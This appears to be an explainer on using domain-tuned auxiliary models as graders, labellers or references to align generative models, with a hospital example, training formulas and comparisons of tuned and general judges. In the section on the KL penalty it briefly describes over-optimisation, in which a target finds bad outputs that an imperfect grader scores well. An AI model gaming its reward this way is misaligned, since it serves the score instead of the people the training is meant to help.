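# Using a domain-tuned auxiliary model to guide the alignment of another generative model

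## What an auxiliary model is and how it can guide another model

An auxiliary model is a machine-learning model that developers tune on specialist knowledge and then use to guide a second model, the target, whose behaviour they want to change. The target is a generative model that produces text, images or protein sequences. Developers use an auxiliary model when the human experts who can tell good outputs from bad ones are too few to supervise the target themselves.

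Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. It has a strong general model and many messages, but only a few hundred physician judgements on what a good reply looks like. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) studied this task at a large academic hospital in the United States, with data in similar proportions. The researchers started from 610,000 patient-portal messages and found 146,000 conversations in which a clinician had replied. The three datasets of clinician responses they then assembled hold 300, 100 and 300 items. The 146,000 replies are good material for imitation, but each records only what one clinician wrote, so they don't show which of two drafts a careful physician would rather send.

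Training generates outputs faster than any medical staff could read them. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs. At one minute per output, a physician working full time would need about 44 years to read them. Guo and colleagues didn't need human readers because they trained the model on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where a program can check the final answer. A program can't check a reply to a worried patient this way, because there is no answer key to compare it with.

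So the hospital might put its physicians' knowledge into an auxiliary model and use that model to review the answers. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, did something close to this in psychiatry, although their targets were small models that a clinic could run on its own machines. Five psychiatry experts wrote a single rubric covering clinical accuracy, clarity and logical order. The team then tuned an auxiliary model, ClinRM, to apply the rubric, using 18,569 question-and-answer pairs drawn from 4,474 psychiatry articles. ClinRM scored the target's answers as it trained on 7,112 questions, so no psychiatrist had to annotate them. On 1,737 difficult test questions, the 4-billion-parameter target improved from 24.76% correct to 30.40%, roughly level with the 30.85% scored by a group of 300 senior medical students.

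Lin and colleagues compared ClinRM's preferences with those of clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. When both stated a preference, they agreed on every pair for clarity. Agreement was lowest for clinical accuracy, the one criterion that requires a psychiatrist's expertise. There they agreed on 71.7% of pairs (147 of 205), while chance agreement would be 50%.

### Why not train the target on the expert labels?

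An expert label is one judgement by an expert: a score, a choice between two outputs, or a written critique. The obvious alternative to using an auxiliary model is to train the target model directly on these labels. This costs less, has fewer parts that can go wrong, and avoids any mistakes an auxiliary model would add.

Its weakness is that three hundred judgements cover only about three hundred situations, often using drafts that some earlier model wrote. As training changes the target, its new drafts look less and less like the ones the physicians judged. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift as a significant limitation of learning from a fixed set of preferences. An auxiliary model can judge drafts written after the experts finished their work, including on-policy ones, which the target itself has just produced.

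Any expertise an auxiliary model offers beyond the labels has to come from another source, such as the psychiatry articles in ClinRM's case. If a few hundred labels are all the domain knowledge available, the benefit of using an auxiliary model is much less clear. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), an analysis of how strong models learn from weaker ones, includes a measure for choosing between direct training and training through a weak intermediary. It divides the error of a strong model trained directly on the few labels by the error of the same model trained through the intermediary, counting in both cases only the error above the attainable minimum. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is the better choice, and it also takes less computing.

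Experts can also contribute something other than verdicts. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians corrected a language model's draft scoring rubrics for 7,034 preference examples, and the team condensed the result into 119 reusable principles for judging medical answers. Other studies involve no experts. To build auxiliary models for four domains, including academia and business, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, had ChatGPT play an experienced practitioner in each. Such an experiment can show that a training scheme works on scarce data, but not that the resulting model knows what a practitioner knows.

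### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

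Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt is called a policy. Researchers mostly work with logarithms because they turn the product into a sum with one term per token.

Fine-tuning shifts a trained model's probabilities by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The hospital would use clinicians' past replies as these examples.

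However, experts often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one. Suppose a patient reports a rash after the second dose of an antibiotic. One draft answer asks about trouble breathing and gives a number to call, and the other recommends a cream. A physician picks the first in seconds. The prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output make a preference pair.

To learn from such pairs, a model needs a link between choices and scores. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry formula. It supposes that each output has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

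$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To build an auxiliary model that produces these scores, developers typically take a language model, add a layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, and train the whole model until the formula gives high probability to the experts' choices. They minimise $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, averaged over the pairs. If the output that the physician preferred leads by 1, this loss is 0.31. If the physician had preferred the other output, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards each other.

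In this formula, only score differences between replies to the same prompt are meaningful. If a reply about a rash scores 7 and a reply about a refill scores 5, the first reply is not necessarily better. The formula also represents quality on a single scale. If physicians are split evenly between two schools of practice, and each school firmly prefers a different draft, the two drafts end up with equal scores, just as they would if every physician were indifferent.

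### Expected reward minus a penalty

Given a score, or reward, the natural next step is to train the target to produce outputs that earn a lot of it. Developers almost never maximise the reward alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, state the objective in its usual form, written here as a quantity to maximise:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

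The policy under training is $\pi_\theta$, the target. The first term is the average reward of its outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, which is normally a frozen copy of the target taken after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the target's own outputs, of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the target favours outputs that are improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

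Suppose only two replies are possible, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. If the target shifts to 90% and 10%, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while its KL divergence from the reference rises from 0 to 0.37. This shift raises the objective from 0.5 to about 0.86 at $\beta=0.1$, but lowers it to about 0.16 at $\beta=2$.

The penalty keeps the target close to the reference policy because the score comes from an imperfect model, which is most reliable on outputs similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, the target will find bad outputs that score well, a failure known as over-optimisation. The size of the penalty varies widely in practice. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the target every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the target close to a recent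 version of itself.

The objective has an exact theoretical solution, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to train the target model on preference pairs without a separate scoring model. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with each probability measured relative to the one the reference policy assigns.

### Five ways to guide a target

An auxiliary model can enter this machinery at five points.

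- It can be a grader, which reads the target's outputs and returns a score that serves as $r$ in the objective or picks the best of several drafts. ClinRM works this way, and the literature usually calls such a model a reward model.
- It can be a labeller, producing answers or preferences on which developers train the target as though experts had supplied them. In *Reinforcement learning for LLM-based explainable TCM prescription recommendation with implicit preferences* (2025), a small model tuned to match symptoms with traditional Chinese medicine prescriptions supplied the preferences for training a larger language model with DPO.
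- It can take the place of the reference policy, so that the target's training depends on which outputs the auxiliary model finds probable. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, put an already tuned model in this position, where DPO normally has a copy of the untrained target.
- It can be the source of a log-ratio reward: the log-probability that the tuned auxiliary model gives an output, minus the log-probability that its untuned version gives the same output. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used this difference to pass on to stronger models what a small one had gained from training in mathematics.
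- It can be a token-by-token teacher, supplying its own next-token probabilities at every point of a text while training pulls the target's probabilities towards them. When the target itself wrote the text, the method goes by the name of on-policy distillation.

These methods require different levels of access to the auxiliary model. A grader or labeller only has to return scores or text, so the hospital could rent one from a vendor. The other three methods need the probabilities that the auxiliary model assigns to particular outputs or tokens, which in practice means having the model's weights or an interface that, unusually, returns those probabilities. The methods also differ in how much feedback they provide. A preference pair gives one choice between two whole replies, whereas a token-by-token teacher gives a correction at every token.

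The choice of method matters a good deal. Feng and colleagues used the same small mathematics model to guide the same stronger target in two ways. Using the small model as a token-by-token teacher made the target worse, while using it as the source of a log-ratio reward made the target better.

The five roles can also be combined. In some of their experiments, Pan and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt from the target model, scored them with an existing grader, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair. The grader served as the labeller, and a second auxiliary model served as the reference policy.

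### Two meanings of "reference"

In the strict sense of "reference", the reference policy is the model in the KL term, and that term penalizes the target for departing from it. A reference model can also mean any model that developers consult for guidance or comparison, which could describe all five roles above.

Researchers use "reference" for different things, sometimes on the same page. Feng and colleagues work with four policies and call two of them references. One is the small auxiliary model before tuning, the "pre-RL reference", whose only role is to have its log-probabilities subtracted from those of the tuned version. The other is the target model's own starting point, which anchors the target through a KL penalty and is a reference policy in the strict sense. Pan and colleagues' "guiding reference model" is the reference policy in the DPO formula, but they use it to change how heavily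 each preference pair counts, and they describe its role as moving from a constraint to a guide. Lin and colleagues also use "reference answer" to mean the answer key.

Readers can therefore tell from the formula what "domain-tuned reference model" means. If the target's probability is divided by the model's, as in $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model is the reference policy. If some other model's probability is divided by it, or there is no ratio, it is a reference only in the loose sense. Using a cardiology model as the reference policy penalises the target for departing from it, even where the cardiology model is wrong, whereas a grader built from the same model only scores outputs.

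### The share of the gap recovered

However an auxiliary model guides the target, researchers commonly measure its benefit by the share of the gap recovered. This is the gain the method achieves divided by the gain that full supervision by real experts would give.

$$\text{share of the gap recovered}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{baseline}}{\text{full supervision}-\text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline scores 60, the method 72 and full supervision 80, the share is $12/20=0.6$. A share of 0 means the method did no better than the baseline, and 1 means it matched full supervision. The share can also be below 0 or above 1.

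*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) popularized the measure under the name "performance gap recovered", in experiments at OpenAI that fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones. Its baseline is the weak model that supplies the labels, and its ceiling is the strong model trained on the true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition. Other researchers use similar-sounding measures with different end points. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses the same model with no training on the task as its baseline, and reports that training on easy examples usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. In a 2026 study of AI agents that devise alignment methods, Anthropic reports the "percentage of safety gap closed", whose baseline is the model being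 trained and whose ceiling is a theoretical perfect score.

The choice moves the number more than one might expect. Suppose that the auxiliary model scores 60 on some test, the untuned target 50, the target with full expert supervision 80, and the target guided by the auxiliary model 72:

| Measure as defined by | Baseline | Ceiling | Share for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | auxiliary model, 60 | full supervision, 80 | 0.60 |
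| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* | untuned target, 50 | full supervision, 80 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | untuned target, 50 | perfect score, 100 | 0.44 |

Anthropic's figures show that the measured result depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. The weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 devised training methods for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and these closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, reached 72%. If the released model were the ceiling, the same result would count as roughly 90%.

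Even with the end points settled, a share describes only one pair of models on one dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the definition from Burns and colleagues to chat preference data. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods reached 0.23, and a team of AI agents reached 0.97. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best ideas to a production model and its data, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The share is also sensitive to measurement error when the gap between baseline and full supervision is small. If the two are only two points apart, a one-point error in measuring the method shifts the share by 0.5.

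The hospital also can't tell from a share of 0.6 whether direct fine-tuning would have worked better. Its target scores 72 with the auxiliary model's help, but it might have scored 74 if fine-tuned directly on the same few hundred judgements. The formula doesn't include the score from direct fine-tuning, so a study has to report it separately.

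## When a domain-tuned auxiliary model is worth building

An expert who judges ten outputs an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to grade 100,000 outputs. If 3,000 expert labels are enough to tune a model that grades the rest, the expert would need only 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks.

This argument from scarcity depends on three premises. Judging outputs must be easier to learn than producing them, since otherwise training the target directly on the labels would help as much. The grader must generalize from a few labels to outputs that no expert has seen. And the target must keep its general abilities while the grader guides it.

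### Is judging easier than producing?

A grader can't hold more information about the experts' preferences than the labels it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealised conditions, training with a grader produces the same policy as direct tuning. They then compared the two routes in practice on text-summarisation models, using the same human preference pairs, starting model and training method (DPO) for both. The direct route trained the target on the human pairs. The grader route trained a grader on those pairs, used it to rank 25 fresh summaries per prompt, and trained the target on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the grader route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the lead stayed roughly constant as the number of pairs varied.

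Swamy and colleagues think using a grader works better because the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the policy for writing one, so it can be learned from fewer examples. To test this, they built two tasks in which judging is no simpler than writing. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and using a grader improved the score by about one point at most. In the second, a summary scored well if it shared words, in order, with a human-written reference, and using a grader brought no improvement. A perfect grader for that task would have to encode the reference text, and a model that encodes the text can write it out.

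Judging may well be easier than producing, but other work casts some doubt on whether that is why a separate grader helps. A model tuned with DPO doubles as a grader, because its log-probabilities imply a score for any output, but these implicit graders are often less accurate than separate ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that they don't have to learn to produce good outputs in order to recognise them, contrary to one common account of why they are less accurate. In its experiments, such models learned to check whether a route visits every point of a network exactly once, without being able to find such a route. The 10 to 12 points are real either way, but uncertainty about their cause makes it harder to predict where else they will appear.

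The task with the hidden reference text is the worrying one for expert domains, because checking a quoted statute or a drug dose takes the same knowledge as supplying it. The premise looks safer for qualities visible in the output, such as whether a reply about a rash asks about trouble breathing. ClinRM, the psychiatry grader, fits this pattern because it agreed with clinicians least often on clinical accuracy.

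*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the grader route compares with DPO given unlimited data. The grader route is at least as good if the grader can represent the experts' true scoring but the target can't represent the ideal policy. DPO is at least as good if the target can represent the ideal policy but the grader can't represent the true scoring, which may be the case when a small grader guides a large target.

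With limited data, the grader can have a statistical advantage. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which outputs have $d$ features but the true score depends on only $k$ of them. After $n$ preference pairs, the estimation errors are of the order

$$\text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{grader: about } \frac{k\log d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the grader's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The grader only gets this advantage if its fitting method favors solutions that use few features. The result comes from a simple linear model, so it shows that a large saving in labels is possible but doesn't establish that a hospital would see one.

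### Reusing the labels and sparing the target

A grader can score as many outputs as developers generate, but scoring more eventually stops helping. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set by having the grader rank summaries for additional prompts, the win rate barely changed. The additional rankings all derived from the same human labels.

The third premise holds automatically if the grader only selects among the outputs of a frozen target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter grader that searches medical literature while it checks an answer's reasoning. The target generated up to 32 answers per question, the grader discarded those it judged wrong, and a majority vote among the rest determined the final answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the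 accuracy of a frozen 7-billion-parameter target rose from 60.96% to 75.26%.

Some of that gain came from voting, which reached 66.38% without any grader. For a 32-billion-parameter target, voting alone raised accuracy from 73.21% to 75.26%, and the grader added only 0.7 points. The untuned model behind the grader scores 70.93% on these questions by itself, so the grader probably couldn't help a stronger target much. If developers train the target against the grader instead of only using it to select outputs, the target's weights change and it can lose general ability. The KL penalty limits that loss but doesn't rule it out.

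None of the three premises requires the grader to be domain-tuned. A general judge, meaning a strong general-purpose model that developers prompt to score or compare outputs, can also grade 100,000 outputs without changing a frozen target. It needs expert labels only to check that it works, and 300 labels take 30 expert hours. The tuned grader requires 270 more expert hours and a training project, so it is worth building only if it outperforms the general judge by enough to justify the extra work.

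### How good are general judges?

General judges are already the usual choice in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found them in 43 of 49 studies, and medically specialised judges in the other six. Agreement between judges and physicians ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as information extraction, where 1 is perfect agreement, and from 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another hardly any better on those harder tasks (0.57 to 0.73), so a tuned grader would have little room to improve on judges that already reach 0.71.

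Experts can also put their knowledge into the judge's prompt as a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, so the judge only has to check each item. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.605, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.589. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best judge reached 0.726 with legal experts. In the clinical study *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three general models matched the expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 rubric items, although these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

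Writing rubrics also takes expert time. If an expert can write four an hour, rubrics for 1,000 prompts take 250 hours, nearly as long as the 3,000 labels. A rubric can be used to grade any number of outputs for its prompt, but each new prompt needs its own rubric.

A general judge that grades human writing well may still be unreliable in training, where it must grade a model's outputs. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, GPT-5.4-mini met a statistical standard for replacing a human reviewer when it graded solutions written by people. On solutions written by language models, it failed completely when measured against the expert who had created the task. The comparison used one expert's judgements and a small judge, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the target's own outputs.

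### LegalRewardBench

In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared general judges with tuned ones on Chinese legal questions. (Franzone and colleagues built a different benchmark of the same name, with labels from AI judges alone.) The team collected questions with reference answers from in-house tasks, earlier benchmarks and exams, and had about 30 models answer them. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote scoring rubrics. The team used fixed rules to score answers to statute-recitation and sentencing questions, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score the rest against the rubrics. They then paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, and five master's students in law checked the pairs.

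The benchmark keeps only the 1,331 pairs on which the student and the automatic score agreed. They cover 41 kinds of task, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, humans agreed with each other 79.2% of the time and with the automatic label 79.9% of the time. The students spent 560 hours checking, or about 25 minutes per pair kept. At that pace, 3,000 labels would take about 1,260 hours rather than 300.

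Each judge picked the better answer in every pair, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.85%. LegalOne-8B, a model tuned for law, scored 74.68%, and the general Qwen3-8B scored 75.69%. The gap is about 13 pairs, too few to rank the two. LegalOne was ahead on legal knowledge (83.50% to 76.47%) but far behind on legal writing (54.84% to 70.56%). Its developers had tuned it to solve legal tasks, which evidently didn't teach it to compare two drafts. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar with medical images, where models built for medicine did little better than chance as judges.

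Reference answers made a much larger difference. With the reference in its prompt, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 77.84% to 86.14%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 working without one. Claude's score rose to 91.81% with the reference. This fits the worry that a judge can't check a quotation from a statute it doesn't know, since the reference supplies the text. On writing tasks, where no single answer is right, references lowered the scores of two of the five judges. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a corresponding risk in question answering, where judges that rely on references alone give low scores to correct answers the references omit. Asking judges to write their own rubrics didn't work as well as giving them an expert's. It made little difference to most judges and lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by almost nine points.

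Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal graders. They sampled six answers per question, had GPT-5.2 score them against the reference answer, and kept the best and the worst as a preference pair. This gave 39,000 pairs, including 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing legal dataset. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to train one kind of grader to return a number, and trained another kind to write a verdict. The table gives percentage accuracy on the benchmark.

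| Way of judging | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| Prompt with reference answer | 82.26 | 71.11 |
| Numerical grader, 6,000 pairs | 68.44 | 73.03 |
| Numerical grader, 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
| Written-verdict grader, 6,000 pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| Written-verdict grader, 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |

Training a numerical grader improved Qwen2.5-7B by about seven points but hurt the newer Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, adding the reference answer to the prompt beat every trained grader by more than three points. The untuned Qwen3-8B also beat every grader trained from Qwen2.5-7B, so a team that had spent months on the older model could have done better by waiting for the next one. Huang and colleagues note that another group used the LegalDelta data to train a legal model directly, with substantial gains, so data that works poorly for tuning a grader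 can evidently still be good for tuning a target model.

This result may not apply to tuned graders in general. The training labels came from GPT-5.2, not from lawyers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a grader trained on a few thousand real expert labels would perform. The benchmark may also favour general judges, because Gemini's scores helped to decide most of the pairs, and any pair on which the student disagreed with Gemini was excluded. The experiment also covered only Chinese law.

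The team also did not use any of these judges to train a target model. In their closest test, ten of the judges picked the best of four answers from Qwen3-4B on 50 questions from each of two other legal benchmarks. The judges' ranking on this test almost matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the best judge raised the average score only from 51.02 to 54.29. Picking one of four answers also carries much less risk of over-optimisation than training does.

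### Where a tuned specialist wins

The best evidence for tuning comes from medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores for open-ended clinical answers. They tested the resulting model, PrecepTron, on five tasks, training it on 2 to 46 patient cases per task.

Tuning improved agreement with the physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On diagnosis cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, which matched the physicians' agreement with each other and exceeded GPT-5's 87%. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, it rose from 46% to 61%, above GPT-5 (30%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (28%) but below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 68% without tuning. Tuning for this task used 93 scored responses to two cases, which a physician scoring ten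 an hour would finish in just over nine hours.

The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the large general judges saw only the published rubric and none of the physicians' scores. Buckley and colleagues tried adding five scored examples to the prompt and using an automatic prompt optimiser, but only with Qwen3-32B, and neither helped consistently. It is still unknown whether GPT-5 or Claude would have caught up if given a few scored examples.

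On the cases with the 19-point rubric, the physicians gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Much of the models' disagreement with the physicians may therefore have been about strictness, which a model can learn from a few examples without learning any medicine. Strictness matters a great deal for measuring how good a system is but much less for training a target, since a judge that is 15 points too harsh on every reply still ranks them correctly. PrecepTron's advantage as a training signal could be smaller than these figures suggest.

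Privacy gives a hospital a stronger reason to tune a model. One of the five tasks used real emergency-department records, which the researchers ordinarily couldn't send to an outside company. PrecepTron runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor inside the hospital. If patient messages can't leave the hospital, the relevant comparison is with the best open model that fits on the hospital's own machines, and the tuned model did better than that one on every task.

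Tuned graders do best on tasks close to the ones they were trained on. In *JudgePanel* (2026), models trained for judging in general didn't consistently beat ordinary ones, but a compact judge adapted to the domain had the best average rank, ahead of much larger models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested specialised judges on new, custom criteria, and each did worse on average than an untuned general model of similar size. A hospital that expects to revise its standards often would have to retrain a tuned grader each time, whereas a general judge would need only a new prompt.

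### Which comparison to run first

The first comparison should be between a strong general judge, equipped with expert-written rubrics and any available reference answers, and a second human expert. It costs little and may show that there is nothing to build. For the hospital, the whole decision could go like this:

1. **Decide whose judgement counts.** Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Two physicians from the chosen group should separately label the same 300 pairs of the target's own drafts. At ten an hour each, this takes 60 hours.
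2. **Run the general judge on those pairs.** If it agrees with each physician about as often as they agree with each other, the hospital should use it and stop here. With 300 pairs and agreement near 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so a lead of two points means nothing.
3. **If the judge falls short, read the disagreements.** Missing facts call for reference answers or a search tool, and a difference in strictness calls for scored examples in the prompt. Tuning makes sense when the physicians consistently prefer something that they can't write down as a rule.
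4. **Tune a small grader on a separate set of labels.** Its rival is the general judge with examples from the same set in its prompt. Without them, the test can't separate the value of tuning from the value of the labels.
5. **Tune a copy of the target directly on those labels.** Physicians should then compare its drafts, without knowing which is which, with those of a target that the grader has guided. If they can't tell the difference, the hospital doesn't need the grader.

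## Building and checking the auxiliary model with few expert labels

A hospital tuning a grader needs expert labels to train and test it. The two sets shouldn't share patients or questions, or the grader can score well by memorizing them. The four steps are choosing a base model, deciding what to ask the experts for, tuning the grader, and testing it on judgements not used in training.

### Choosing a base model

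The choice of base model, the language model that tuning starts from, can matter more than the tuning. In the legal experiments by Huang and colleagues, an untuned newer model beat every grader tuned from an older one. Larger base models do not reliably produce better graders. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tuned seven open models on the same preference pairs and tested them on 373 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark that measures whether a judge prefers answers that stick to the supplied documents. Ministral-8B reached 72.7% and the smaller Gemma 2-2B 69.1%, while Qwen3.5-27B, which the team had to compress to fit in memory, reached 67.4%.

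Trying several base models is easy compared with getting expert time. All of the team's training and testing took 88 hours on a single graphics processor. The grader also inherits values from its base model, and testing its accuracy on expert pairs may not reveal them.

A grader needs fewer expert pairs if it has already learned to compare answers in general. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a language model, tuned it into a general grader on fewer than 200,000 everyday preference pairs, and then tuned that into a domain grader on domain pairs. Using a wider mix of general pairs in the second stage helped the domain grader keep its general judgement, as did training it to imitate the preferred answers as well as rank them.

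### What to ask the experts for

An expert can label a preference pair in seconds, but the label doesn't show how much better the chosen draft is, or why. Scores carry more information. If a physician scores four drafts of the same reply, the scores imply up to six comparisons and also reflect how strict the physician is.

However, scores are only useful if they are reasonably stable. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on six dimensions. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. But the hospital can easily run the same check by mixing twenty old drafts into each physician's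 next batch without pointing them out.

The same study also casts doubt on whether a written explanation is worth many labels. The researchers used model editing, which changes selected weights directly, to make Llama-3.1-8B score proposals as a particular expert would. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the background information lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points, and raised it for only one. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have described a tidier process than the one they followed. The criteria were also general, whereas the rubrics that worked well for professional questions listed what one particular answer must contain. Any guidance physicians write should probably be about specific cases.

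Experts can also mark the individual steps of an argument. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models inserted errors into sound medical reasoning and 86 physicians checked the results. An 8-billion-parameter grader tuned on 6,870 of these questions scored 86.6% on a measure that balances finding errors against not flagging correct steps. The best of 20 models that were only prompted, some of them built for medicine, scored 75.4%. This comparison favours the tuned grader because the same process produced the training and test errors. The physicians' contribution is clearer, since in otherwise matched training runs their review raised the share of errors found by 6.55 points and cut false alarms on sound reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%.

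Demonstrations, meaning examples of good work, often take no extra expert work to collect, because experts produce them anyway. The hospital's 146,000 clinician replies are demonstrations, but they contain no rejected alternatives, so training a grader on them takes an extra step.

### Two kinds of grader

A scalar grader, usually trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, reads the prompt and the draft once and returns a number. A generative grader writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, such as "A is better". According to *CAMEL* (2026), scalar graders are fast and stable but give no reasons, while generative graders show their reasoning but use more compute with every token they write.

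If training needs a number, developers can get one from a written verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the usual method, which takes the log-probability of the verdict token after the explanation $e$:

$$r=\log \pi_\phi(\text{“A”}\mid x,\,y_A,\,y_B,\,e)$$

A grader that gives "A" a probability of 0.9 returns a score of −0.11, and one that gives it 0.6 returns −0.51. But once a model has reasoned to a verdict, it usually gives that verdict a probability close to 1, whether the chosen draft is slightly better or far better. This may explain a result in *RRC* (2026), which trained both kinds of grader from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same labelled pairs. The generative grader ranked responses much better, but using its scores in reinforcement learning brought only marginal improvement.

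Scalar graders seem to need more data. *PaTaRM* (2025) attributes the weak results of its own scalar graders to a small training set. With enough data, a scalar grader can be very good for its size. *RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark of varied preferences, compared an 8-billion-parameter scalar grader with a prompted general model of 235 billion parameters. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 69.97% and 69.77%, but the scalar grader's rankings were far more consistent (58% against 16%).

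A hospital that has a few hundred labels and wants to choose between drafts and read the reasons for each choice should start with a generative grader. A scalar grader makes more sense if its scores will be used to train the target model and there are plenty of general preference pairs to train the grader on first.

A generative grader needs examples of reasoning to train on, but experts don't have to write them. For *JudgePanel*, several models debated each labelled pair, and the researchers kept only the debates that reached the labelled verdict. They used 200 to 500 such debates per benchmark to specialise a grader, which raised its accuracy on the 620 pairs of JudgeBench from 74.5% to 77.9%. The labels came from datasets with known answers, not from experts. The filter lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict, and with two options a random guess passes half the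 time.

### From 100 legal questions to 1,220 preference pairs

Franzone and colleagues got more use out of expert work than most. They started from an existing dataset of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question comes with a reference answer and the handbook passage that supports it.

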